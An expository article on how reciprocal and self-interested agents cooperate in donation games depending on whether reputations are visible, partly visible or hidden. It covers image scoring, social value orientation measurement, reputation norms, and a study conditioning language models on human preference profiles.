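# Cooperation between reciprocal and self-interested agents when reputations are visible, partly visible or hidden

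## The two kinds of agent and the three states of a record

Suppose a stranger asks an agent for help. The agent would lose 6 points by helping, the stranger would gain 15, and the two are unlikely to meet again. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such encounters to study cooperation where no contract or court enforces it. Some agents help because they want to return good behaviour. Others help only when they gain from it, usually because someone they will deal with later can find out. Most populations contain both kinds, so the amount of help depends on the proportion of each and on how much of each agent's past conduct the others can see.

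The two numbers come from a laboratory experiment in Zurich, which Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) describe in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*. They ran five sessions of 16 students each. In each of 80 periods, a computer paired the students at random and made one student in each pair the donor. The donor could spend 6 points to give the recipient 15, or do nothing, and the recipient made no decision.

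### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

This is a donation game, in which one agent can give up c points to give another a larger benefit of b points. Here c = 6 and b = 15, so c/b = 0.4, and each act of help produces a net gain of b − c = 9 points. In the Zurich version, only one agent chooses. If both agents choose simultaneously whether to help, each agent's payoff is as follows.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
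|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | b − c = 9 | −c = −6 |
| **Agent refuses** | b = 15 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns 6 points more by refusing than by helping, whatever its partner does, but two agents earn 9 points each if both help and nothing if both refuse.

Not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, describe the whole family with two positive numbers, g and l. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g, and a lone cooperator loses l. So g is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l is what it saves by defecting against a defector. To put the donation game on this scale, divide every payoff by b − c:

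- lone defector: b/(b − c) = 1 + c/(b − c), so g = c/(b − c)
- lone cooperator: −c/(b − c), so l = c/(b − c)

With 6 and 15, both come to 6/9, or 2/3.

In other prisoner's dilemmas g and l differ. One of Heller and Mohlin's examples has g = 1 and l = 3, so defecting is more tempting against a partner who will also defect. Another has g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, so defecting is more tempting against a cooperator. In the donation game g and l are equal, because a donor gives up 6 points whoever receives the help. A donor who treats a generous recipient better than a stingy one must therefore prefer to return good behaviour or be concerned about what happens later.

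Helpers do badly without any such reason. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) considers a population of N agents who meet at random and either always help or always refuse. A helper earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a refuser, however many helpers there are. In a group of 16, the difference is 6 + 15/15 = 7 points per round. The 15/15 term arises because a helper cannot be its own partner, so it meets helpers slightly less often than a refuser does.

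### What each agent does unseen

The clearest difference between reciprocal and self-interested agents is how they behave when nobody they will meet later, including their present partner, can act on that behavior.

A self-interested agent cooperates only when doing so raises its own expected total payoff. When no one sees its choice, helping earns it nothing in return, so it keeps its 6 points. A reciprocal agent helps those it believes to be cooperative and withholds help from others, even when no one sees its choice.

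Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, also distinguish reciprocity from the cooperation of people who expect to gain from it later, and from altruism, which they define as unconditional kindness. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, use "strong reciprocators" for people who reward and punish with no gain to themselves. The "reciprocal altruists" of the biological literature, despite their name, are self-interested agents in the sense used here, because they reward and punish only when it serves their long-term interest. Strong reciprocators will also punish at a loss to themselves, but the donation game doesn't allow this, because the only sanction is to withhold help, which saves 6 points.

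The remaining two agents are simpler. An unconditional helper helps everyone, and an unconditional defector helps no one. Both are committed agents, meaning they follow a fixed rule whether or not it benefits them.

| Agent | Unseen, partner has a good record | Unseen, partner has a bad record | Seen, partner has a good record, helping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | helps | refuses | helps |
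| Self-interested | refuses | refuses | helps |
| Unconditional helper | helps | helps | helps |
| Unconditional defector | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The self-interested agent behaves like an unconditional defector unless someone is watching. The reciprocal agent differs from an unconditional helper only when its partner has a bad record.

Theorists often describe agents by their rules of behaviour and leave out their motives. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists the four rules that are possible when a reputation is either good or bad: help everyone, help only the good (a "discriminator"), help only the bad, or help no one. A reciprocal agent is a discriminator by preference. A self-interested agent adopts whichever rule benefits it most in its current setting. It might discriminate in a town where people gossip, but help no one once it leaves.

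Fehr and Gächter report that in laboratory games played only once, between 40 and 66 percent of subjects made reciprocal choices, and between 20 and 30 percent behaved completely selfishly. If r is the share of reciprocal agents in a population, a reasonable first guess for r is about one half. This guess is rough because the figures come from several different games and some subjects fit neither description. People also differ in how much they care about others, and psychologists express the degree as an angle called social value orientation.

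### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A reciprocal agent needs some basis for believing that a partner is cooperative. In direct reciprocity, that basis is the agent's own experience. For example, Ada helps Ben today because he helped her last week. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps or refuses someone because of how they treated third parties. Ada might help Ben because she heard that he helped Carla. She is then relying on Ben's reputation, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes as a signal of past behaviour.

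Self-interested agents can use both channels too. Ada may help Ben because she expects Ben to repay her, or because Carla will hear of it and treat her better. Helping for the second reason is strategic reputation building.

An agent's record is the stored list of what it did, and its reputation is what others believe about it, usually after looking at the record. A rule of assessment turns the record into a reputation. A crude rule counts acts of help. A more careful rule also takes into account whom the agent refused to help, so that refusing a known defector doesn't harm the agent's reputation.

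Researchers separate the channels by controlling who meets whom. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study a learning program in a donation game, with rating platforms such as Uber and Airbnb in mind. In one version, each agent acts as donor to each other agent exactly once, so nobody can repay a past favour more than once, and reputation links one encounter to the next. In another version, the rounds repeat and both channels operate. Every agent maximises only its own total reward, so any help that emerges has to raise the helper's total.

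Outside the laboratory, the importance of indirect reciprocity probably depends on group size. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that it matters most in mid-sized groups such as small towns, political parties and business networks. In smaller groups people meet often enough to repay each other directly, and in larger ones information about a person is too sparse or distorted by the time it reaches others. Their experiment does not test this idea, though the idea is consistent with how direct and indirect reciprocity work.

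### Three states of a record, and three things "hidden" can mean

A record is visible when future partners see all of it, partly visible when they see a sample or a noisy version, and hidden when they see none of it. The symbol q stands for the chance that an agent sees a partner's record.

In Zurich, if a participant had a "public" score, the next donor they met saw how many times they had helped and refused in their last five turns as donor, while a "private" score was not shown. Heller and Mohlin study partly visible records, where each agent sees k of the partner's past actions, drawn at random. A small sample can easily miss occasional refusals. An agent who refuses one time in ten has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, chance of showing no refusals in a sample of two actions. Experiments with AI systems also vary whether reputations are visible. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) places nine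 self-interested language-model agents in a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, once without gossip and once with gossip that all of them can read.

"Hidden reputation" is an ambiguous phrase, however, and its three meanings have quite different effects.

The helper's own record may be hidden from future partners. Engelmann and Fischbacher give the example of a visitor who stays in a small town long enough to hear the local gossip but leaves before people learn how the visitor has behaved. Suppose Ada is the visitor and has heard that Ben is generous to his neighbours. If she is self-interested, she has no reason to help him, but if she is reciprocal, she still has the same reason to help because she knows what he has done.

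It can also mean that the helper cannot see the partner's record. Now Ben is the newcomer, and Ada has lived in the town all her life. Everyone will hear whether she helped him, so a self-interested Ada still has a reputation to protect. A reciprocal Ada wants to treat Ben as he deserves but knows nothing about him, so she has to guess based on people in general. Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that a 1998 model by the economist David Levine implies that a donor should treat a recipient without a visible score like the average recipient.

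In their experiment, each participant had a public score for 40 periods and a private score for the other 40, so donors of both kinds met recipients of both kinds. Reputation building cannot explain why a donor with a private score would favour recipients with good public scores.

Finally, the record may be visible while the motive behind it is hidden. Ada can see that Ben helped on all five of his last five turns. He may be reciprocal and have met five deserving people, he may help everybody, or he may want to keep his score high. The difference matters if she is about to leave him her house keys, because nobody will be watching him then. It may also change what she feels she owes him. According to *Why social preferences matter* (2002), a reciprocal person judges whether an act is kind by the intention behind it as well as by its consequences.

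Refusals raise the same problem. If Ben's score is four out of five, he may have refused a free-rider who deserved it, or he may have just wanted to keep 6 points. To tell which, a donor would have needed the scores of the people Ben had refused, which the Zurich scores did not include.

Publishing more of the record solves the first two kinds of hiding. It does much less to reveal motives and may make them harder to infer, because a wider audience gives self-interested agents more reason to behave like reciprocal ones.

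### What a single act of help reveals

Suppose Ada watches Ben help Carla, who has a good record, with half the town looking on. Before this, Ada thought it equally likely that Ben was reciprocal or self-interested. If helping pays in public, both kinds of agent help, and Bayes' rule leaves her where she started:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

If self-interested agents help in public only 60 percent of the time, the probability she assigns to Ben being reciprocal rises only modestly, from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 percent.

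Ben's unseen acts would reveal far more about him. A self-interested Ben would refuse to help when unseen, so one act of help would show that he is not self-interested. One refusal to help somebody with a bad record would then show that he does not help unconditionally. But Ada does not see these acts, and if Ben knew that she or her friends would hear of them, they would not be unseen. The most revealing behaviour is therefore visible mainly to people outside the game, such as an experimenter who reads the log afterwards.

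Engelmann and Fischbacher criticized an earlier helping experiment by Seinen and Schram because every player who had a score had a public one. When player A helped player B, who had a good score, A might have been rewarding B or trying to improve A's own score. Fehr and Fischbacher argue more generally that people outside the laboratory nearly always have several possible motives for an altruistic act.

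A single refusal is just as hard to interpret. Fehr and Gächter describe a game in which four people hold 20 tokens each, and every token invested in a common project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone invests everything, and with 20 if everyone keeps everything. Self-interested players keep their tokens because each one they invest returns only 0.4 to them. Reciprocal players who expect the others to keep their tokens will do the same, so an observer who sees all four refuse can't tell which kind each player is.

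Observing the same person in both conditions works better. Of the 80 participants in Zurich, 20 never helped while their scores were private but helped several times while their scores were public, as a self-interested agent should. However, 8 of those 20 clearly favoured recipients with good scores. Engelmann and Fischbacher take this as a sign that these eight also cared about giving others a reason to help. At least some of this favouritism has a simpler explanation, which is that a donor who already intends to help four times in five loses nothing by saving the refusal for someone with a bad score.

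## Measuring how much an agent cares about others

Psychologists use a simpler task than the Zurich helping game. They ask people to divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, who can't respond and whose past they know nothing about. This removes most motives other than generosity, so the amount people give mostly reflects how much weight they put on someone else's payoff relative to their own. This weight is their social value orientation (SVO).

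### The slider task

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the version of the test that many researchers now use. The test has six lines, each running between two ways of dividing points between the test-taker and another person. The test-taker marks the division they like best on each line. The lines connect four divisions, each representing an ideal type. With the test-taker's payoff first, these are (50, 100) for an altruist, (85, 85) for a prosocial person, (100, 50) for an individualist and (85, 15) for a competitor, who wants to be as far ahead of the other person as possible.

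| Line | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Cost to self of 1 more point for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 0 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | no cost, both gain |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 |

The score is an angle, which depends on the average amounts over the six lines:

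θ = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

The formula subtracts 50 because the four ideal points lie roughly on a circle around (50, 50). Suppose Ada keeps 80 points on average and gives 70. Her angle is arctan(20/30), or about 34°. Ben keeps 90 and gives 60, so his is arctan(10/40), or about 14°.

| Category | Angle | Score of a perfectly consistent person |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 61.39° |
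| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | −16.26° |

Ada is prosocial and Ben is individualistic. Each cut-off lies halfway between the scores of two neighbouring types, as 22.45° does between 7.82° and 37.09°. No one has observed behaviour to change at that point.

The scores are fairly stable. When 46 of Murphy and colleagues' participants did the task twice, a week apart, their two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 Dutch people for six months and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.84 from one month to another. The average angle was 28.4°, but this describes few people well, because the scores peaked near 8° and 35°. De Matos Fernandes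 and colleagues recommend using the angle itself instead of sorting people into categories, which makes the measure less stable.

Careless answers are harder to deal with. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* reports that the slider had the highest retest reliability of the three measures compared, but that it classifies random answers in an unbalanced way. This may be because someone who marks the middle of every line keeps 80 points and gives 62.5, for an angle of 22.6°, which is almost exactly on the border between individualistic and prosocial and far from the other two categories.

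### From an angle to a decision

To predict what an agent will do in another game, we can turn its angle into a utility:

U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

At θ = 0° only the agent's own payoff counts, and at 45° both payoffs count equally. In the running example, the agent helps when 15 sin θ > 6 cos θ, which means tan θ > 0.4, or θ above about 22°.

Ada's tan θ is 20/30, so 15 points for a stranger are worth 10 of her own points to her, and she gives up the 6 points to help. Ben's is 10/40, so the same 15 points are worth only 3.75 to him, and he refuses. Ben would help if doing so in public brought him later benefits worth more than 2.25 points, while an agent at 0° would need more than 6.

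This utility only approximates how people answer the slider. An agent that maximised it would mark the end of a line every time, unless it was indifferent. It would give the same six answers and score 7.8° with any weight between 0 and 0.41 on the other's payoff, and would score 37.1° with any weight between 0.43 and 1. The task therefore distinguishes people well when helping means giving up about 0.4 points for each point the other person gains, as in the running example, and much less well at other rates. Someone who scores 7.8° would almost certainly refuse to give up 6 points for a stranger to get 15, but might give up 2.

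Two people with the same angle can also have different motives. A person who always equalises payoffs scores 37.48°, which is within the range for people who always maximise the total. Murphy and colleagues added nine more lines to separate the two motives. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54 percent were closer to equalising and 45 percent were closer to maximising the total. These motives can conflict in a donation game. If donor and recipient start level, one act of help adds 9 points to the total but leaves the donor 21 points behind. If Ada loses β points of utility for every point of difference, helping is now worth 10 − 6 − 21β to her, so she refuses if β is above 0.19.

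A bigger limitation is that a fixed angle can't produce a reciprocal agent, because the utility doesn't depend on what the partner has done. Ada helps a generous recipient and a known free-rider alike, and Ben refuses both when no one is watching.

### Concern that depends on the partner

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a utility that can. Agent i has a coefficient of altruism a_i between −1 and 1, which other people can't observe. It is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful people. When agent i deals with agent j, the weight that i puts on j's payoff is

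(a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the agent's concern is the same for everyone, as it is with a fixed angle. If λ is positive, the agent cares more about partners whom it believes to be altruistic.

When λ = 0.5, a donor with a_i = 0.5 who believes that the recipient is just as altruistic gives the recipient's payoff a weight of (0.5 + 0.25)/1.5 = 0.5. The recipient's 15 points are then worth 7.5 to the donor, more than the 6 points the donor gives up to provide them, so the donor helps. If the donor believes that the recipient is selfish, with a_j = 0, the weight falls to 0.33 and the 15 points are worth only 5, so the donor refuses. This donor is a reciprocal agent because it helps only recipients it believes have an a_j above 0.2.

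Without a record, the same donor uses the population average. If some people have a = 0.5 and everyone else has a = 0, the donor helps an unknown recipient when altruists make up more than 40 percent of the population. So when records are hidden, even an agent that wants to reciprocate may help everyone or no one.

Levine made λ positive because of results from the ultimatum game. One player demands part of $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Rejecting $2 when the other player would get $8 makes sense only for someone who puts a weight below −0.25 on that player's payoff. With λ at 0, Levine could infer from the rejections how much spite there was in the population. But the players making the demands came from the same population, and people that spiteful should have demanded much more than they did. With a positive λ, even a fairly altruistic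 responder may reject a large demand because it is a sign of spite, so fewer spiteful people are needed to explain the rejections.

The model still requires a lot of spite. Its baseline estimates imply that 72 percent of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. Slider answers show far less spite. On line 1, people can cut the stranger's payoff from 85 to 15 points without lowering their own, yet the Dutch participants left the stranger with about 80 points on average. Their choices were hypothetical, but that seems unlikely to explain such a big gap. The idea that concern depends on the partner seems much more reliable than these particular estimates.

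### Do people with higher angles reciprocate more?

The angle predicts cooperation, though not strongly. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people do the slider task and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, and the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020), pooled 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six kinds of game. SVO had the highest correlation with prosocial behaviour of any trait, at 0.26, which leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. Thielmann and colleagues add that some of this correlation probably arises because the SVO questions are like small games.

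Their results for separate games are more informative. The correlation was 0.28 in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.40 for people deciding how much to return to someone who had trusted them with money, although the second figure comes from only six samples. It was −0.03 for people deciding whether to reject an ultimatum offer, so the angle is informative about giving but apparently not about retaliation. The near-zero correlation fits the utility above, since an agent with any angle from 0° to 90° should accept every offer that leaves it something.

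To measure reciprocity, researchers need to vary what the partner does. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) did this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, using a common-project game played once. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and a third were free-riders. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out, simple altruism can't explain the conditional cooperators, because an altruist in this game should contribute the same amount whatever the others do.

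In *The Importance of Reciprocity*, Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023) compared the two measures in 521 people. They already had each person's slider score when they ran a similar one-shot game in groups of four, giving each person €2. Each euro contributed cost the contributor 50 cents and gave the other three members 50 cents each, so the ratio of cost to benefit was one third. An agent with a fixed angle above about 18° should have contributed the full €2, and an agent with a smaller angle should have contributed nothing.

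Of the 356 prosocial participants, 296 were conditional cooperators and 7 were free-riders. More surprisingly, 106 of the 157 individualists were also conditional cooperators, and only 27 were free-riders. The test for conditional cooperation was lenient, because any reliable upward trend counted. But participants with angles below the prosocial cut-off still gave on average 62 cents more for each extra euro the others gave, compared with 80 cents among those above it. The correlation between a person's angle and this slope was only 0.21. Earlier findings were mixed, and one study that Bartosch and Mischkowski cite found a link only when participants had to decide quickly.

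The slope correlated much more strongly, at 0.64, with participants' statements that they wanted to reciprocate. But they made these statements just after filling in the contribution schedule, so they may simply have been describing what they had just done.

Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, used the slider to measure reciprocity. 148 people each chose one of four divisions between themselves and a stranger, without knowing that anyone would see it. Another 148 people then did the slider task for an unknown partner, and again for four partners whose choices they had seen. There was no later round, so nobody could gain by rewarding a partner or looking generous.

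| Partner's earlier choice | Average angle | Average price people would pay to give the partner 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° | 0.42 |
| Competitive | 12.4° | 0.25 |
| Individualistic | 17.7° | 0.35 |
| Prosocial | 28.7° | 0.58 |

At a price of 0.4, as in the running example, the average participant would help the prosocial partner and refuse the competitive and individualistic ones. The result for the unknown partner is unclear, because the average price is just above 0.4 while the average angle is just below the 22° threshold. Participants also varied widely. About 10 percent didn't react to their partners at all, and 24 percent were, oddly, more generous to the competitive partner than to an unknown one.

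The results support Levine's idea that people care more about altruistic partners, but not his assumption that this concern rises linearly with the partner's altruism. Partners who had chosen the altruistic division, keeping 50 and giving 100, got an average angle of 28.5°, no higher than partners who had split 85 and 85. People seem to care whether a partner is decent, but not much about how generous the partner is beyond that.

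Ackermann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's angle towards an unknown partner and how much that angle changed in total. But people with high angles mostly became less generous to selfish partners, while people with low angles mostly became more generous to kind ones. This may be partly because someone who gives a stranger almost nothing can't give a selfish partner much less.

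This makes the individualists in Bartosch and Mischkowski's game less puzzling. A low angle shows that someone gives little to a stranger they know nothing about. They might still give more to someone who has treated them well, so they aren't necessarily a self-interested agent in the sense used here. The share of individualists is therefore a poor estimate of the share of self-interested agents, and subtracting it from 1 gives a poor estimate of r. The conditional measures are closer to what r stands for, and they give estimates from a half to nearly four fifths. But they only measure how people respond to the way a partner treats them or their own group. Neither experiment tested whether people would respond the same way to someone who had been kind to a third party.

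Selfish people have a reason to misreport their social value orientation if others treat them according to it. In *Information on social value orientation and cooperation in public goods games* (Chai, 2022), group leaders could send a message about their orientation before followers contributed. Most prosocial leaders told the truth, while most other leaders claimed to be prosocial or hid their orientation. Followers contributed more after a prosocial message, and its content affected them more than its credibility.

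### Giving the task to language models

The slider needs only text and numbers, so researchers can give it to a language model as easily as to a student. They can also put a slider score into a model's instructions and see whether its choices change. Saponara, Abels and colleagues did both with eight models, including four of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026).

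The models played two versions of the centipede game, for which Saponara and colleagues had data from more than 300 people. Two players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes three quarters of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and share the pot equally in the other. If the first player takes on the first turn, that player gets 30 points and the partner gets 10. If the first player passes and the second takes, they get 20 and 60. A player who passes on the first turn therefore gives up 10 points so that the partner gains 50, a ratio of 0.2. By the fifth turn, a player who passes gives up 90 and the partner gains 130, a ratio of 0.69, so a player needs a larger angle to keep passing for the partner's sake.

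Without further instructions, most of the models chose almost deterministically, and several took the pot at nearly every turn. Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the slider answers of real participants, along with the resulting angle and category, and told it to act accordingly. They did this for 56 sets of answers and weighted the results by how common each set was among the participants. The average gap between the models' probability of taking and that of humans fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version with the equal split, and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the other. Higher angles generally made the models less likely to take, as they do with people.

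The fit was still poor in many cases. In the version that ends with nothing, a player that tossed a coin at every turn was closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models, even after conditioning. The best fit in the equal-split version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had mostly failed the test of its understanding of the game. It may have matched the human averages without working out the payoffs.

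These results also show only that a model can follow a description of someone's preferences. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment with much blunter instructions. Copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash told to be cooperative spent about five times as much on a shared settlement as copies told to be selfish.

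When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the slider task without assigning them an angle, the scores depended on how the task was presented. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself, and as prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Listing the options in reverse order lowered the average score across models, although GPT-5.4's rose. The models' average scores all lay between the common human scores of 8° and 37°, but this means little because random choices would average around 23°. The scores also had no detectable relation to how the models played the centipede games by default. The models had reasoning switched off, and models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

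The slider angle is therefore not a usable estimate of how much these eight models care about a partner. A programmer who trains a learning agent from scratch can write the angle into its reward, but researchers have to infer a language model's weight on other people's payoffs from its behavior in the game itself.

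## When a visible record makes helping pay

A self-interested agent spends 6 points on helping a stranger only if a better record will bring it more than 6 points later. The value of a good record depends on how often others see it and what they do when they see a bad one.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a simple way to turn a record into a reputation, which they called image scoring. Every agent starts with a score of 0, which rises by one each time the agent helps and falls by one each time it refuses, whoever the recipient is. An agent's strategy is a number k, and it helps anyone whose score is at least k. With k = 0, for example, it helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

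In one simulation, 100 agents with random values of k met in 125 random pairs per generation, with a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 1. Each agent had only 2.5 encounters on average, so it could almost never repay a past favour. Agents with more points left more offspring, and after 166 generations every agent had k = 0. However, c/b was only 0.1, compared with 0.4 in the running example.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated agents that considered only their own scores, not the recipient's, when deciding whether to help. These agents helped in less than 0.1 percent of encounters. A good reputation brings no benefit in such a population because nobody treats its owner any better.

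Agents that looked at both scores, and could stop helping once their own was high enough, helped in more than half of encounters. When everyone saw every act, agents with the most common strategy stopped once their own score reached 1. When only about half of a population of 20 saw each act, they kept helping until it reached 4, presumably because many of their good deeds went unnoticed.

### How often others must see the record

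*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a short derivation of how visible records need to be. Suppose a population contains defectors, who never help, and helpers, who help everyone except partners they know to be defectors. An agent knows its partner's reputation with probability q. In each encounter both agents choose whether to help the other, and their average payoffs are as follows.

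| | Partner is a helper | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper earns** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Defector earns** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

If nearly everyone is a helper, only the first column matters. Helpers then do better than defectors when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > c/b

In the running example, q has to exceed 0.4. At q = 0.8, a defector gets help from one helper in five and averages 3 points per encounter, while a helper earns 9. At q = 0.3, the defector averages 10.5 and earns more than a helper. Nowak and Sigmund, who had found the same condition in 1998, compare it to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which evolution favours helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b.

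The condition specifies when helpers can hold out against a few defectors, but not how they could get started. A lone helper among defectors loses 6(1 − q) points per encounter, while the defectors lose nothing.

It also assumes that reputations already exist. A defector whom nobody has seen refuse still gets help, so the game must last long enough for a bad reputation to hurt. In Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model, where an agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With c = 6 and b = 15, the threshold is 2.3 rounds for q = 1, 3 rounds for q = 0.8, and 9 rounds for q = 0.5.

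The same number of observers supports less cooperation in a larger population. When about 10 randomly chosen agents saw each act, cooperative strategies (those with k of 0 or less) made up on average 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and 18 percent of a population of 100. This agrees with Engelmann and Fischbacher's suggestion that indirect reciprocity matters less in large groups.

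### When only some agents care about records

Nowak's calculation assumes that almost everyone refuses to help known defectors. Suppose instead that only a share r of the population withholds help from agents with bad records, and everyone else ignores records. Ben is self-interested and has just met Carla, who has a good record. Whether he helps her will determine his reputation until he is next a donor. If agents are donors and recipients equally often, he will need help once, on average, before then.

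When he does, his record will matter only if the donor is one of those who care about records and also sees his, which has probability r × q. In that case he gets 15 points if he helped Carla and nothing if he refused. Helping Carla therefore brings him r × q × 15 points on average and costs him 6, so it pays when

r × q > c/b

If everyone sees Ben's record (q = 1), helping benefits him only when at least 40 percent of the population is reciprocal. The required share rises to 50 percent at q = 0.8 and 80 percent at q = 0.5. Below q = 0.4, no share is enough, because even if everyone were reciprocal, they would see his refusals too rarely.

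This example is only an illustration, but Nowak and Sigmund derive almost the same threshold for a population of discriminators, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. If w is the chance of another round, helping everyone yields a higher payoff than helping no one when r × q exceeds (c/b) × (2 − w)/w. This threshold approaches c/b in very long games. In games that average 10 rounds, it is 0.49 in the running example, so Ben would need 49 percent of agents to be reciprocal at q = 1 and 61 percent at q = 0.8.

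Unconditional helpers don't count towards r. They would help Ben whether or not he helped Carla, so they give him no reason to help her. A self-interested agent may therefore still do better by refusing to help, even when most of the population helps unconditionally.

Estimates of r from one-shot laboratory games range from 40 to 66 percent, which suggests that records must be quite visible when helping costs 6 points. With 66 percent reciprocal agents, q must exceed about 0.61, and with 40 percent, Ben would only break even with a fully visible record. If helping cost 1.5 points, a population with r = 0.5 would need only q > 0.2.

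### What it costs to refuse a defector

Now suppose Ben meets Dan, who has never helped anyone. Under image scoring, refusing Dan lowers Ben's score just as refusing Carla would. So if Ben gains by helping Carla, he also gains by helping Dan.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives the general condition under which a donor gains by helping. The amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation, must be greater than c. When everyone discriminates and all records are visible, a good reputation is worth b, or 15 points. Image scorers ignore who the recipient is, so the result is the same for Carla and Dan.

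Self-interested agents who guard their records will therefore help everyone. If everyone in the population is like this, Dan gets as much help as anyone else, so a good reputation no longer brings any benefit and Ben loses his reason to help even Carla.

Image scoring can work only if enough agents refuse to help defectors even when refusing loses them points. With r = 0.5 and all records visible, a reciprocal donor in Ben's place who refuses Dan saves 6 points now but loses 7.5 later, so punishing Dan leaves the donor 1.5 points worse off. Refusing would save the donor points if nobody could see it.

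Refusals also spread from one agent to the next. In a simplified version of Nowak and Sigmund's model, an agent has a good reputation if it helped on its last turn as donor. Suppose 90 percent of agents are discriminators, 10 percent are defectors, everyone sees every action, and all begin with good reputations. A discriminator then has a good reputation only if its latest recipient had one, so the share of agents with good reputations falls by a tenth every round. It is 66 percent in the fifth round and 39 percent in the tenth. By the tenth round, most agents with bad reputations are discriminators who refused somebody with a bad reputation.

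Mistakes can start the same process even when there are no defectors. According to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable when agents make errors, so other strategies can invade a population that uses it. Leimar and Hammerstein also argued that image scorers would lose out to other types.

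In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learning agents moved from always refusing to discriminating under image scoring. This is weak counterevidence because the simulation made them refuse every recipient with a bad reputation. They only had to learn how to treat those with good reputations, so they couldn't learn that refusing left them worse off.

### Judging an act by its recipient

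The economist Robert Sugden had described a way around this problem in 1986. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, everyone in his model starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help somebody in good standing. Ben can therefore refuse Dan without harming his reputation. In the example with 10 percent defectors, all the discriminators would stay in good standing as long as nobody made a mistake.

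In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for the rules of this kind that best sustain cooperation. Observers in their model can consider whether the donor helped, whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad, and whether the donor's earlier reputation was good or bad. Observers can judge the donor good or bad in each of the eight resulting situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. There are also 16 ways of acting, because a donor can help or refuse for each of the four combinations of reputations. Of the 4,096 combinations of judging and acting, eight keep cooperation nearly complete and resist invasion by any other way of acting. Researchers call them the "leading eight".

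| Donor's earlier reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

The eight ways of judging differ only in the three entries marked "either", which give 2³ combinations (*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, 2023). Under all eight, donors help recipients with good reputations, and donors with good reputations refuse to help those with bad ones.

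The second row of the table solves the problem with Dan. If Ben has a good reputation, he keeps it when he refuses Dan, so helping Dan would lose him 6 points and gain him nothing. Refusing Carla would still lose him a reputation worth 15 points. A self-interested Ben now helps Carla and refuses Dan, just as a reciprocal agent would. Under the third row, agents with bad reputations can regain good ones by helping someone with a good reputation.

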